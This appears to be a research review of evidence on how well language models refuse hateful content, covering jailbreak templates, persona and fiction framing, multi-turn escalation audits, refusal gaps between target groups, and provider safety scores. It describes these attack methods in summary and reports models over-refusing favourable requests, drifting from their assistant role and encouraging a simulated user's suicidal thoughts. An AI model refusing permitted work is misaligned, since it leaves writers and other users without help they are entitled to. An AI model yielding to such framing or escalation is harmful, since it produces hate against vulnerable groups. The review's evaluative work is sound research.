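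It is harder to tell what changed in GPT-4. Shen and colleagues accessed OpenAI's models through general names, which the company can point to a new version at any time. Becker and colleagues used dated versions from January and April 2024, so the two studies may have tested different weights under one name. OpenAI could also have added or tightened a filter without changing the weights.

Becker and colleagues report that one of the two templates still worked on GPT-3.5 and the other had stopped working, which accounts for most of the 700 or so extra refusals. A general gain in resistance would more likely have weakened both templates. The change looks more like a fix for one known prompt, or for similar prompts, though two templates are too few to be sure.

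### What zero hateful outputs can prove

A count of zero doesn't mean that the chance of failure is zero. Suppose each output has the same chance *p* of being hateful, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

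With *n* = 1,836, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.16%. A model that failed slightly more often than that would produce at least one hateful output in 95% of tests of this size.

The 0.16% figure makes the models look more resistant than the evidence supports, though. Half of the requests asked for nothing hostile, so answering them without hate shows little resistance. The hostile requests were nearly identical except for the group's name, and each was sent three times. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the next, so the outputs provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. How much less depends on what one wants to generalise to.

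| What counts as a trial | Trials without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any output | 1,836 | 0.16% |
| An output to a hostile request | 918 | 0.33% |
| An output to a plain hostile request | 306 | 1.0% |
| A distinct plain hostile request, ignoring repeats | 102 | 2.9% |
| An adversarial template | 2 | 78% |

Only the last row bears on adversarial prompts. If someone drew two templates at random from all those in circulation and neither worked, as many as 78% of the rest might still work. The two tested here were not drawn at random. They had already worked against earlier models, and they were public, so the people who train models to resist such prompts could read them. OpenAI may not have trained on these two, but they are among the prompts it would most likely have covered.

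Judging by their refusal counts, the newer models seem to respond more to the template than to the request inside it. GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 times. Only 918 of the requests it received were hostile, so it must have refused at least 603 of the 918 neutral or favourable ones. A model that refused everything inside a template (1,224 outputs) and every plain hostile request (306) would have refused 1,530 times, very close to the observed total. Becker and colleagues don't break the counts down by model and type of prompt, so this pattern is a guess, but it fits gpt-oss-20b just as well.

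Refusing those wrapped requests is sensible, given the templates' instructions. But most of the 1,836 outputs may reflect only an ability to recognise a notorious kind of prompt. If so, they are weak evidence of how models handle a hostile request disguised in an unfamiliar way.

The judge could also have missed some hate, but probably not much. In the sample that people checked, it caught 92% of the hateful outputs. If its mistakes were independent, it would be very unlikely to miss even five hateful outputs in a row. But they may not be independent, because the judge and GPT-5-nano belong to the same family of models and may miss the same kinds of hate. The people checking agreed with the judge on all 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano and all 100 from gpt-oss-20b. By the formula above, they could still disagree with it on up to about 3% of each model's outputs, or about 54 of the 1,836.

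### A zero without the provider's filter

Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-nano through OpenAI's paid interface, so its zero rate reflects the model combined with any safeguards OpenAI runs around it. They ran gpt-oss-20b on their own institute's computers, without any OpenAI filter, and it still wrote nothing hateful. This is the best evidence in either study that a model can refuse both plain hostile requests and these two templates through its trained weights alone.

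The two models also gave almost the same number of non-hateful answers, 315 for GPT-5-nano and 316 for gpt-oss-20b. If one of them did this without a provider's filter, a filter isn't needed to explain the other's result, although it may have helped.

Becker and colleagues used each model's default configuration and don't report a system prompt for gpt-oss-20b or how much reasoning they let it do. The model normally writes out some reasoning before its answer, and the researchers limited responses to a length of 256. If the limit covered the reasoning too, some responses may have stopped before the model reached an answer, and a judge could easily mistake such a fragment for a refusal. This probably didn't happen often with harmless plain requests, since the number of answers roughly matched the number of those requests. Wrapped requests might have needed longer reasoning, so a few failures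 there could have gone unnoticed.

Mistral's model also ran without a provider's filter, and it complied with nearly everything. How a downloadable model responds before anyone alters it therefore depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do, not just on the fact that it can be downloaded.

### Answering hateful messages

A user can also push a model toward hate without asking for it, by sending a hateful message. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) tested this on seven models, now several generations old, using more than 26,000 English messages with no task or instructions attached. They tested one of the seven, an early version of Mistral's 7B model, a second time with the standing safety instruction that its developer supplies.

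The messages came from two research collections. CONAN, which other researchers had assembled for work on rebutting hate, contains fewer slurs than the cruder Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset. An automatic classifier labelled all the replies, and people labelled samples of 100 per collection. The classifier's figures need caution, because it labelled 21% of Gemini Pro's replies to the cruder messages hateful, while people found hate in 1% of their sample. It seems to flag rebuttals that repeat hateful wording. When Piot and Parapar instructed Mistral's model to rebut the cruder messages, people judged all 100 sampled replies to be rebuttals, but the classifier still flagged 18% of them.

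The hand-labelled results are more trustworthy, but they don't describe typical replies. For the openly hateful messages, the researchers sampled only from cases where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply.

| Model | Hateful replies, CONAN | Hateful replies, cruder messages | Hateful replies, politely worded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 56% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 61% | 18% |
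| Mistral 7B | 69% | 68% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instruction | 32% | 41% | 11% |
| Vicuna 7B | 4% | 58% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The models that avoided hate did so in different ways. GPT-4 almost never refused. It rebutted 71% of the CONAN messages and answered most of the others with a harmless continuation of the conversation. Gemini Pro cut off 81% of the same exchanges by declining or returning an error message. Google supplies Gemini with separate safety classifiers, so Gemini's figures probably reflect both the model and a filter. Both models wrote almost no hateful content, so comparing them by refusal rate alone would make GPT-4 look much weaker than it was.

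Llama 2's result is odd because its developer had tuned this version for chat, yet it refused none of the 200 sampled messages. One possible explanation is that the messages reached the model as bare text, without the markers that show a user is speaking, and it continued them as a base model would. That would fit the view that resistance is a learned default belonging to the assistant character, but Piot and Parapar didn't test this explanation.

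For the last column, Piot and Parapar had Llama 2 rewrite 100 other CONAN messages in polite language, and two people checked that each was still hateful. The researchers conclude that a polite tone leads to fewer hateful replies. That looks right for the models that did worst, but the comparison is rough because the openly hateful messages in the table were selected as hard cases. For the original wording of the same 100 messages, they have only the classifier's labels, which put Llama 2 at 57%.

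For the three most restrained models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the evidence suggests the opposite. Together they gave hateful replies to 20 of 300 polite messages, compared with 1 of 300 openly worded CONAN messages. The counts are small and the two sets contain different messages, but a model that has learned to react to open hostility could well miss the same view in courteous language. The classifier often missed it, recognising 75% of the original messages as hateful but only 17% of the polite versions.

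When Piot and Parapar gave the models a plain instruction not to engage with hate, the share of replies to CONAN messages that the classifier flagged fell from 68% to under 1% for Llama 2 and from 59% to under 1% for Mistral's model. An instruction to rebut the hate reduced the shares to 11% and 16%, respectively. Retraining on a fixed refusal message worked as well as the first instruction for Llama 2 but left Mistral's model at 21%. Piot and Parapar took only the hateful messages from the two collections, so these figures don't show whether the instructed or retrained models would have started refusing ordinary conversation.

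These results predate current products, and the exact rates shouldn't be applied to newer models. The tested models could evidently do much better than they did by default, but the person running them decided whether they would.

### Hate scores in providers' own reports

Most of the available figures for current models come from the providers, which publish reports on their safety tests called system cards. OpenAI's system cards give a score for hate on "production benchmarks", which are conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use.

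OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists scores of 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.965 for GPT-5.6 Luna, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.3 Instant and the first two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 1.000, and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.965.

These scores measure the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's policies, not the share that are refusals or hateful. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an earlier form of the measure, in which a language model checks whether the output breaks the relevant policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls the current measure the safe completion rate and defines it in much the same way. A refusal passes, and so does a rebuttal or a useful answer that stays within the policy. A score of 0.982 means that 1.8% of responses broke OpenAI's rules, which may not match the UN definition used in HateBench.

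The Astra card also says that OpenAI runs these evaluations without system-level safeguards, so that the scores reflect the model's own behaviour. If the August scores were produced the same way, they test the weights more directly than most outsiders could with a commercial model. OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy to show progress. This makes the error rates higher than one would expect in ordinary traffic, so a fall from 1.000 to 0.965 doesn't mean that 3.5% of hateful requests now succeed.

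The fall may be due to chance. One failure in 57 conversations gives a score of 0.982, and two give 0.965. A larger set could produce the same scores, but if the hate benchmark is that small, the best and worst models in the list differ by only two conversations. A model that fails on 5% of similar cases could still get a perfect score on 57 of them. OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat between runs and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

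OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. Astra's score for hate fell on requests that combine text and images, but not by a statistically significant amount.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, overall behaviour comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to the company's previous models on prompts related to its usage policy. These summaries pool hate with the other subjects the policy covers, so a model could get somewhat worse at refusing hateful requests and better at refusing others without changing either summary.

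The Astra card reports a separate test of adversarial prompts, whose design fixes a weakness of HateBench. OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to break its earlier models, and it took half of the test prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Astra's success against that half therefore can't come from having seen that attacker's prompts in training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates and calls Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, again without the production safeguards. But the fixed set of prompts covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks and has no category for hate, so the test can't show whether the improvement extends to hateful requests.

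## Assigned characters, fiction and long conversations

HateBench used templates that assigned the model the role of a chatbot without moral rules, a kind of prompt that newer models seem to recognise. Most personas are less conspicuous, such as a resentful uncle in a short story or a demagogue in a classroom debate. Novelists and teachers often have good reason to ask for such portrayals of prejudice, so a model that refused them all would refuse much legitimate work.

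A persona also determines whose words the model predicts. Tuning ties the model only loosely to the assistant character, but that tie can persist after someone assigns a role. When Lu and colleagues gave models roles such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically took on the job while still describing themselves as AI. Models are presumably more likely to keep refusing when they have only partly adopted a role than when they speak entirely as someone else.

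An assigned character doesn't have to be a bigot to elicit hateful content. Conspiracy Watch describes a test for antisemitism in which researchers attributed a query to an "objective" persona, and several chatbots then argued that the Holocaust had not happened or gave instructions for attacking Jews. The test shows that this method can work, but not how often it does.

### ChatGPT with a persona in 2023

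In an early large study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 90 personas written into the system prompt. Most were historical figures, and the rest were common names or generic characters such as "a good person". For the main results, they asked the model for negative remarks about subjects including religions, races, countries and professions. They recorded how often it answered and used Perspective, Google's automatic scorer, to rate the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1.

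| Persona | Requests answered | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 52% | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 86% | 0.40 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 |

Telling the model to speak like a normal person nearly tripled the share of requests it answered, and personas of businesspeople raised it fourfold. Toxicity changed little in either case. Apparently, any kind of persona could weaken refusal, but how toxic the answers were depended largely on the character.

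The toxicity scores cover rudeness about doctors and the United Nations as well as hateful content. Deshpande and colleagues also took the highest score among five outputs for each persona and subject, so a persona for which the model answered more often had more chances of a high score. That can't explain the whole rise, because toxicity also rose, from 0.09 to 0.42 for "a bad person", in a separate test where the model completed each phrase only once. The model they tested is also long out of date.

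### PersonaHate and its refusal rates

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent experiment, measured hateful content directly. The researchers wanted varied machine-written hate speech for training detectors. They selected 2,285 character profiles, of which GPT-4o had inferred 1,285 from hateful posts on 4chan's politics board. The other 1,000 came from a general-purpose collection. Each prompt combined a profile with a short fiction-writing task about one of 34 groups. Half the prompts called for favourable views of the group and half for hostile ones. Each of the eight models received 155,380 prompts.

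The researchers also compared this approach with direct requests for hateful content on three commercial models, using 3,400 prompts per condition. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude-3-Haiku. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have followed them. The researchers used the companies' paid interfaces, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the models' weights.

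Refusals were counted by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". This method can miscount, because a fictional character can use those words and a model can decline without them. A second check looked for disguised refusals, such as answers that discussed hate speech in the abstract, and flagged another 8.6% of outputs across the eight models and 14.0% of Claude's.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the character from that of the story, because the direct requests had neither. A request for fiction with no character profile might have lowered refusals just as much.

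A more serious problem is that all three persona figures match, to the decimal, the refusal rates for the full run of 155,380 prompts, half of which asked for favourable views. A separate sample of 3,400 would be unlikely to reproduce all three so exactly. If the figures come from the full run, part of the fall in refusals is due to easier requests.

GPT-4o-mini answered 70.5% of all prompts. Half of the prompts were favourable, so even if it answered every one of those, it must have answered at least 41% of the hostile ones. That is still a large change, since it refused 96.2% of direct requests. Gemini answered 20.1% of all prompts and Claude 12.3%, and favourable prompts could account for nearly all of those answers. Claude wrote about 820 hateful texts in the full run after refusing every direct request, so the new framing had some effect on it, but the effect on hostile requests could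 be far smaller than the headline figure.

### Refusing and avoiding hate

Zhang and colleagues had six automatic judges label every answer, and counted an answer as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hateful. They report the share of prompts each model answered and the share of those answers that were hateful. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prompts that led to hateful text.

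| Model | Prompts answered | Hate rate | Prompts leading to hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

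GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-7B refused about equally often, but Qwen produced hateful text more than four times as often. GPT-4o-mini evidently avoided hate mostly by responding with text that wasn't hateful, while Claude did so mostly by refusing.

Half the prompts asked for favourable views, so the rate on hostile prompts may be up to twice the figure in the last column, or about 5% for GPT-4o-mini, 1% for Claude-3-Haiku and 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably close to these limits, because four judges would rate few favourable monologues as hateful.

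The results depend on the judges, though. Four of the six, including all three commercial models, had also written some of the texts. A model that withholds whatever it classifies as hate will tend to get a lower hate rate when it is also a judge. Counting the further 11% of answers that only two or three judges labelled hateful would raise the overall hate rate from 13.9% to about 25%. However, the panel agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 87% of a sample of 400 texts, and on 98% of those where all three people agreed.

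The paper reports a hate rate for GPT-4o-mini of 21.3% with personas derived from 4chan and 6.8% with general ones, but an overall rate of 3.6%. These figures are inconsistent, because an average of the first two must lie between them. The overall rate is probably correct, since the eight models' overall rates together reproduce the paper's total of 109,788 hateful texts. The two persona rates average about 15% when weighted by the number of personas, so they may describe all eight models pooled. Characters drawn from hateful posts plausibly lead to more hate, but these figures don't show how much more for GPT-4o-mini.

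### Whether a villain's monologue is a failure

Before labelling, the researchers removed formatting such as character names and stage directions, so the judges saw only the speech. A convincing bigot's lines in a novel would therefore count as hate speech. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a label of hateful or not hateful can't capture intent, quotation or context. Under this report's working definition, too, a monologue that demeans a religious group is hateful content whoever speaks it. People disagree about the separate question of whether a model does wrong by writing it.

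Those who would allow models to voice hateful characters can point out that fiction has always given terrible people their own voices. A racist character who speaks mildly is often badly written, and may make racism seem more reasonable than it is. Readers know that a character's opinions aren't necessarily the author's, and there seems little reason to treat a model's portrayal as a statement of its own views.

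Refusing such requests also has a price, which PersonaHate happens to reveal. Even if all of Claude-3-Haiku's answers went to favourable prompts, it refused at least 75% of them, and by the same reasoning Gemini-2.5-Flash refused at least 60%. A writer who wanted a character to speak warmly about immigrants would usually have got nothing. (Some of these characters came from hateful posts, so their praise might have been unpleasant too, but that can't account for refusals on this scale.)

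The case against writing such a speech starts with how easily it can be copied out of its story. PersonaHate had no novel to write. It used a fictional setting to get text and then discarded the setting. Readers who didn't know where the samples came from took 59% of the machine-written texts for human ones, compared with 77.5% of real social media posts. The researchers were building detectors, a purpose most people would approve of, but the same kind of story could hide a harmful purpose just as well, so it is poor evidence of what a user intends.

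Much of the disagreement about hateful content in fiction is over whether the harm lies in the text or in its use. If the text itself is harmful, a fictional setting changes little. If the harm lies in its use, the model has to infer that use from clues, such as whether the request is part of a larger story and whether the speech serves the plot or characters. The amount of hateful text requested is a better clue than either, since no novelist needs 100,000 hateful monologues. A model answering a single request can't see how many others the same person has made, but a provider monitoring the account can.

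Fiction is a much weaker excuse when the text contains usable instructions. In an audit of four chatbots, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (*Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026) found that Google's Gemini app completed a fictional teenager's case file with specific overdose information in two of six attempts. The fictional setting doesn't make that information less dangerous. A hateful monologue usually doesn't give readers a comparable means of causing harm, and its effect depends far more on who reads it and in what setting.

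A model can also write a prejudiced character without producing a standalone tirade. It might have other characters answer back, or show the prejudice through the character's actions. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that a model can often accept the task without writing what judges call hate. The results don't show whether its monologues were good as fiction, and a novelist might reasonably find them useless.

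### Pressure over many turns

A long conversation can make a hateful request look like a small step. Each time the model replies, it receives the whole exchange, including its own earlier answers. If it has already written a sweeping generalisation about a group, a slightly harsher version fits what came before, and no single message has to resemble the blatant requests it learned to refuse. Safety training may also be poorly suited to preventing this gradual shift. Steel and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues suggesting that such training mainly shapes the opening words of a reply. They also cite Rahman and colleagues, who in 2025 reported success rates of up to 98% for adaptive attacks over several turns, including 96% against a model that had seemed nearly immune to single prompts.

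Their own audit, from May and June 2026, used one language model to play a determined user and another to score each reply. The simulated user opened on a harmless topic and escalated for up to 20 turns. A conversation counted as a failure if any reply complied fully, with convincing and specific content. Across six kinds of harm, 145 of 420 conversations failed (35%). Failure rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through a developer interface, to 67% for the Gemini app.

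Fomenting hatred was one of the six kinds of harm tested. In 12 conversations with each of the seven systems, in English and French, the attacking model sought content that presented a religious minority as a threat to society or dehumanised a racial or ethnic minority. Claude's app refused throughout, and Meta AI never complied. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed once in 60 conversations across all kinds of harm, so at most once in the 12 about hatred. The audit doesn't give separate hatred results for ChatGPT or Gemini, and these can't be inferred from their overall attack success rates of 38% to 67%, because success varied widely between kinds of harm.

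Twelve conversations without a failure are weak evidence. By the formula used earlier for counts of zero, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Meta AI's result is also weak evidence about gradual pressure, because a filter blocked 87% of its conversations across all the harms, often at the harmless opening message, so the conversations seldom escalated.

The 20 turns also gave the attacker up to 20 chances, so some of the failures may come from repeated tries rather than from wearing the model down, and the audit doesn't separate the two. Across repeats of the same test, some attempts succeeded and others failed in 27% of the combinations of system, language and goal, and in 50% of those for Gemini. Part of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time.

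A model can also start behaving badly when nobody is trying to make it do so. Lu and colleagues tracked how far three open-weight models moved from their assistant character during conversations. The models stayed close to it during coding and other well-defined tasks, but reliably moved away in response to emotional disclosures and questions pressing them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. These findings did not concern hateful content, but a user venting a grievance against women or migrants may well create similar conditions.

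Such a user may never ask for hateful text, and the chatbot can fail merely by agreeing. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, examined this danger in general chatbots and in companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. It covered antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. It warns that many of these systems tend to flatter their users, who may come to trust and depend on them. It also distinguishes priming a user for extremist ideas, reinforcing those ideas, and escalating toward action. A test that counts only explicit hateful text could miss much of the reinforcement.

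The Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation has run on 11 chatbots, focuses on violence. The foundation grew out of an international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice explained the benchmark's design to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* In some scenarios, users seek information, and the test is whether the chatbot notices a risk and declines to answer fully. In others, users express grievances, and the test is whether the chatbot avoids escalating them ideologically. Because the people consulted disagreed about where harm begins, a chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges say it does.

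Elevate's failures don't measure how often a chatbot produces hateful content. A chatbot that endorsed violence against politicians should fail even if no protected group was involved, and the benchmark's criteria might not cover a demeaning joke about women.

Some newer models are more cautious on related tests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measured how often models tried to persuade someone of harmful positions. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of cases on unambiguously harmful topics. The later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, but Google's Gemini tried more often than before.

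## Which groups and languages are protected less, and what over-refusal costs

Most of the rates given so far are averages over many target groups, so they can hide that a model reliably refuses requests targeting one group but complies with those targeting another. Researchers look for such gaps by changing only the group named in a request.

### Changing only the name

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly machine-written prompts, and left a blank in each for the target. They filled each blank with each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They sorted the answers into refusals, compliance, and partial refusals, which did the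 task but added a disclaimer or an ethical objection.

Among religions, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. The models generally refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

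With this many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how large the differences were, using Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (the group makes no difference to the type of answer) to 1 (the group determines it). With three types of answer, *V* = √(*χ*² / 2*N*), where *χ*² is the test statistic and *N* is the number of answers. If every prompt got an answer, *V* for gender was 0.33 in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o, and *V* for nationality was 0.23 in Llama and 0.17 in GPT-4o. So the group named in the prompt had a modest effect in most cases, and the type of request mattered much more.

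Khorramrouz and Levy tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off, and again with them set to block only text very likely to be unsafe. The overall mix of answers barely changed, which suggests that most refusals came from the model itself or from safeguards that users can't adjust. But the test statistic for differences between groups roughly doubled for nationality, gender and religion, and rose even more for sexual orientation. The filters may have made the protection less even without making it much stronger, although one run per setting is weak evidence.

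The researchers argue that a model should judge a request by its content and intent, not by the identity of its target. They also want protection to be even because people can adapt hateful text about a poorly protected group to target a well-protected one. A model's strongest refusals therefore protect people less than they seem to if the model complies when someone names another target.

### Who tells the joke

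Refusals can also depend on who is supposed to be speaking. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes that a person with one identity might tell about a person with another, then swapped the two. They used 80 request templates, some benign and some malicious, and 33 identities. For each pair they calculated the gap

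|*R*(*A* → *B*) − *R*(*B* → *A*)|

where *R*(*A* → *B*) is the refusal rate for jokes by *A* about *B*. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the pairs with the largest gaps in six of the study's ten categories, so it overstates the typical gap.

| Direction refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
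| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Grok's small gaps show that it treated most pairs evenly. They don't show that it protected anyone, because a model that wrote every joke would also have no gaps.

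Kim and colleagues also compared these refusal rates with the rates for jokes about the same targets with no speaker specified. Specifying a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. Specifying a straight speaker raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points.

Many people judge jokes similarly and think it worse to mock those with less power. Kim and colleagues object that the models stereotype some groups as weak and treat membership in others as a sign of bad intent. Their objection is persuasive for malicious requests, since a joke written to degrade someone is hateful whoever tells it. It is weaker for mild teasing, where the speaker's identity affects how listeners take the joke. But a user can claim any identity and the model can't check, so a rule that relaxes for certain speakers is easy to exploit.

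### Why Jews drew both the most refusals and the most hate

In PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues had eight models write monologues for fictional characters. When the models answered, the hate rate ranged from 3.5% for monologues about atheists to 27.0% for those about Jews. It was 22.8% for Muslims, 21.4% for migrant workers and 19.8% for women, but 4.5% for men and 3.6% for heterosexual people.

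This result is compatible with what Khorramrouz and Levy found, though it may look like the reverse. The models in PersonaHate refused prompts about Jews more often than prompts about any other of the 34 groups, answering only 56% of them, compared with 71% for men. When they did answer prompts about Jews, they wrote more hate.

The refusals could have inflated the hate rate. If the cautious models refused most prompts about Jews, more of the remaining answers would have come from permissive models. Counting hateful texts as a share of all prompts removes this effect, and the gap hardly shrinks. By this measure, 15.1% of prompts about Jews led to hateful text, compared with 2.4% of those about atheists.

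The judges probably account for some of the spread in hate rates. On texts from HateBench, one of the six, Llama Guard 3, had an F1 score (which reflects both missed hate and false alarms) of 92.8% for Christians but only 63.5% for heterosexual people. A judge like this could miss hate against heterosexual people and make their rate look low, but that wouldn't explain why the rate was just 5.1% for Christians, the group it scored best on. The voting threshold matters more. If texts with two or three of the six votes also counted as hateful, the rate would rise to about 36% for Jews and 10% for heterosexual people, who would become the lowest group. The highest rate would then be less than four times the lowest, instead of nearly eight times.

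The characters are another likely cause, because those drawn from 4chan presumably target the same groups the forum targets most. Comparing the groups using only the general-purpose characters would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't break the group rates down by character source.

The remaining explanation is the models themselves, which learned from the web what people say about each group. Antisemitic writing contains many old and elaborate conspiracy theories that a model can imitate, while hostility to atheists has fewer set phrases. The experiment can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of the characters. Still, every group was tested with the same characters, and GPT-4o-mini voiced them while rarely writing hate. The differences between groups are therefore at least partly a failure of the models, even if other characters and judges would change the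 numbers.

### What the ADL AI Index scores

The best-known comparison of current companies' models on antisemitism measures how well they detect and counter it, rather than how often they refuse requests. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published this AI Index in January 2026. According to the ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. They used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and AI systems assessed the answers.

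JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The ADL says the index measures how well models "detect and counter" antisemitic and extremist narratives. A model can score badly without writing anything hateful, for example by accurately summarising an antisemitic article without objecting to it. Models scored worst on document summaries and best on survey questions. Daniel Kelley of the ADL told JNS that researchers asked for talking points supporting an article that denied the Holocaust, and gave higher scores to models that declined and explained why. A bare refusal would presumably have scored lower than an explained one, though both avoid producing the hateful text.

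Grok's 21 and Claude's 80 therefore don't measure how often each model wrote hateful content or resisted attempts to elicit it. The ADL designed the chats to resemble ordinary use, not the efforts of bad actors, so the scores are weak evidence of how models respond to adversarial prompts. Some failures did involve producing hate, including a video script promoting a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of banks. Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026) mentions a separate ADL study, from December 2025, that tested more directly what models would supply to someone with violent aims. All six companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

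The index has three categories: "anti-Zionist", "extremist" and "anti-Jewish", which covers classic antisemitic ideas. The ADL's treatment of anti-Zionism as a kind of antisemitism is the part most open to dispute. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition, which the ADL supports, lists denying Jews the right to self-determination among its possible examples of antisemitism. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021, says that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself. A model that described anti-Zionism as a political position could therefore fall short under the Alliance's definition but be correct under the Declaration.

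Some of the content in this category is not in dispute. In one test, researchers showed models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and asked for talking points to support the claim, which many models supplied. "Zionists" plainly stands in for Jews in that conspiracy theory, which would count as antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration too. Under this report's working definition, an attack on Zionists is hateful when it works as an attack on Jews, but not when it is an argument about a state or a nationalist movement.

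The ADL found that models were generally better at rebutting anti-Jewish claims than anti-Zionist ones. Some of that difference may come from real blind spots, such as failing to recognise an old conspiracy theory with a new word in it, and some from models declining to take the ADL's side in a political argument. Models usually did worst on the extremist category, which depends less on the definition of Zionism. Kelley suggested that companies concentrate on catastrophic dangers, such as help with bombs and chemical weapons, and give less attention to the beliefs of particular extremist movements.

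### The same question in another language

Providers do much of their safety work in English, and its effects may not carry over to other languages. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, the ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the war and antisemitism, ten times each in English and Persian. *Lost in Translation* reports that every model was less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question contained a common Persian adjective that derides people for supposedly Jewish traits. Gemini called it antisemitic in English, but its Persian answers mostly discussed geopolitics. Grok firmly rejected a claim about Jewish control of the American president in English, but in Persian it denied only the crudest version.

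Some of the gap came from missing sources and outdated information, which had nothing to do with hate. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, and several models answered in Persian as if the war had not started. A model can't easily rebut a conspiracy theory about an event it has no information on.

The researchers read the answers closely but didn't score them, so the study can't show how large the gap was. They compared English answers with machine translations of the Persian ones, which could have softened or sharpened the wording, and a native speaker reviewed only a sample of 20. The stated design would produce 640 answers, not the 800 the ADL reports. Still, the difference in links doesn't depend on translation, and the examples are clear enough that a real gap is likely.

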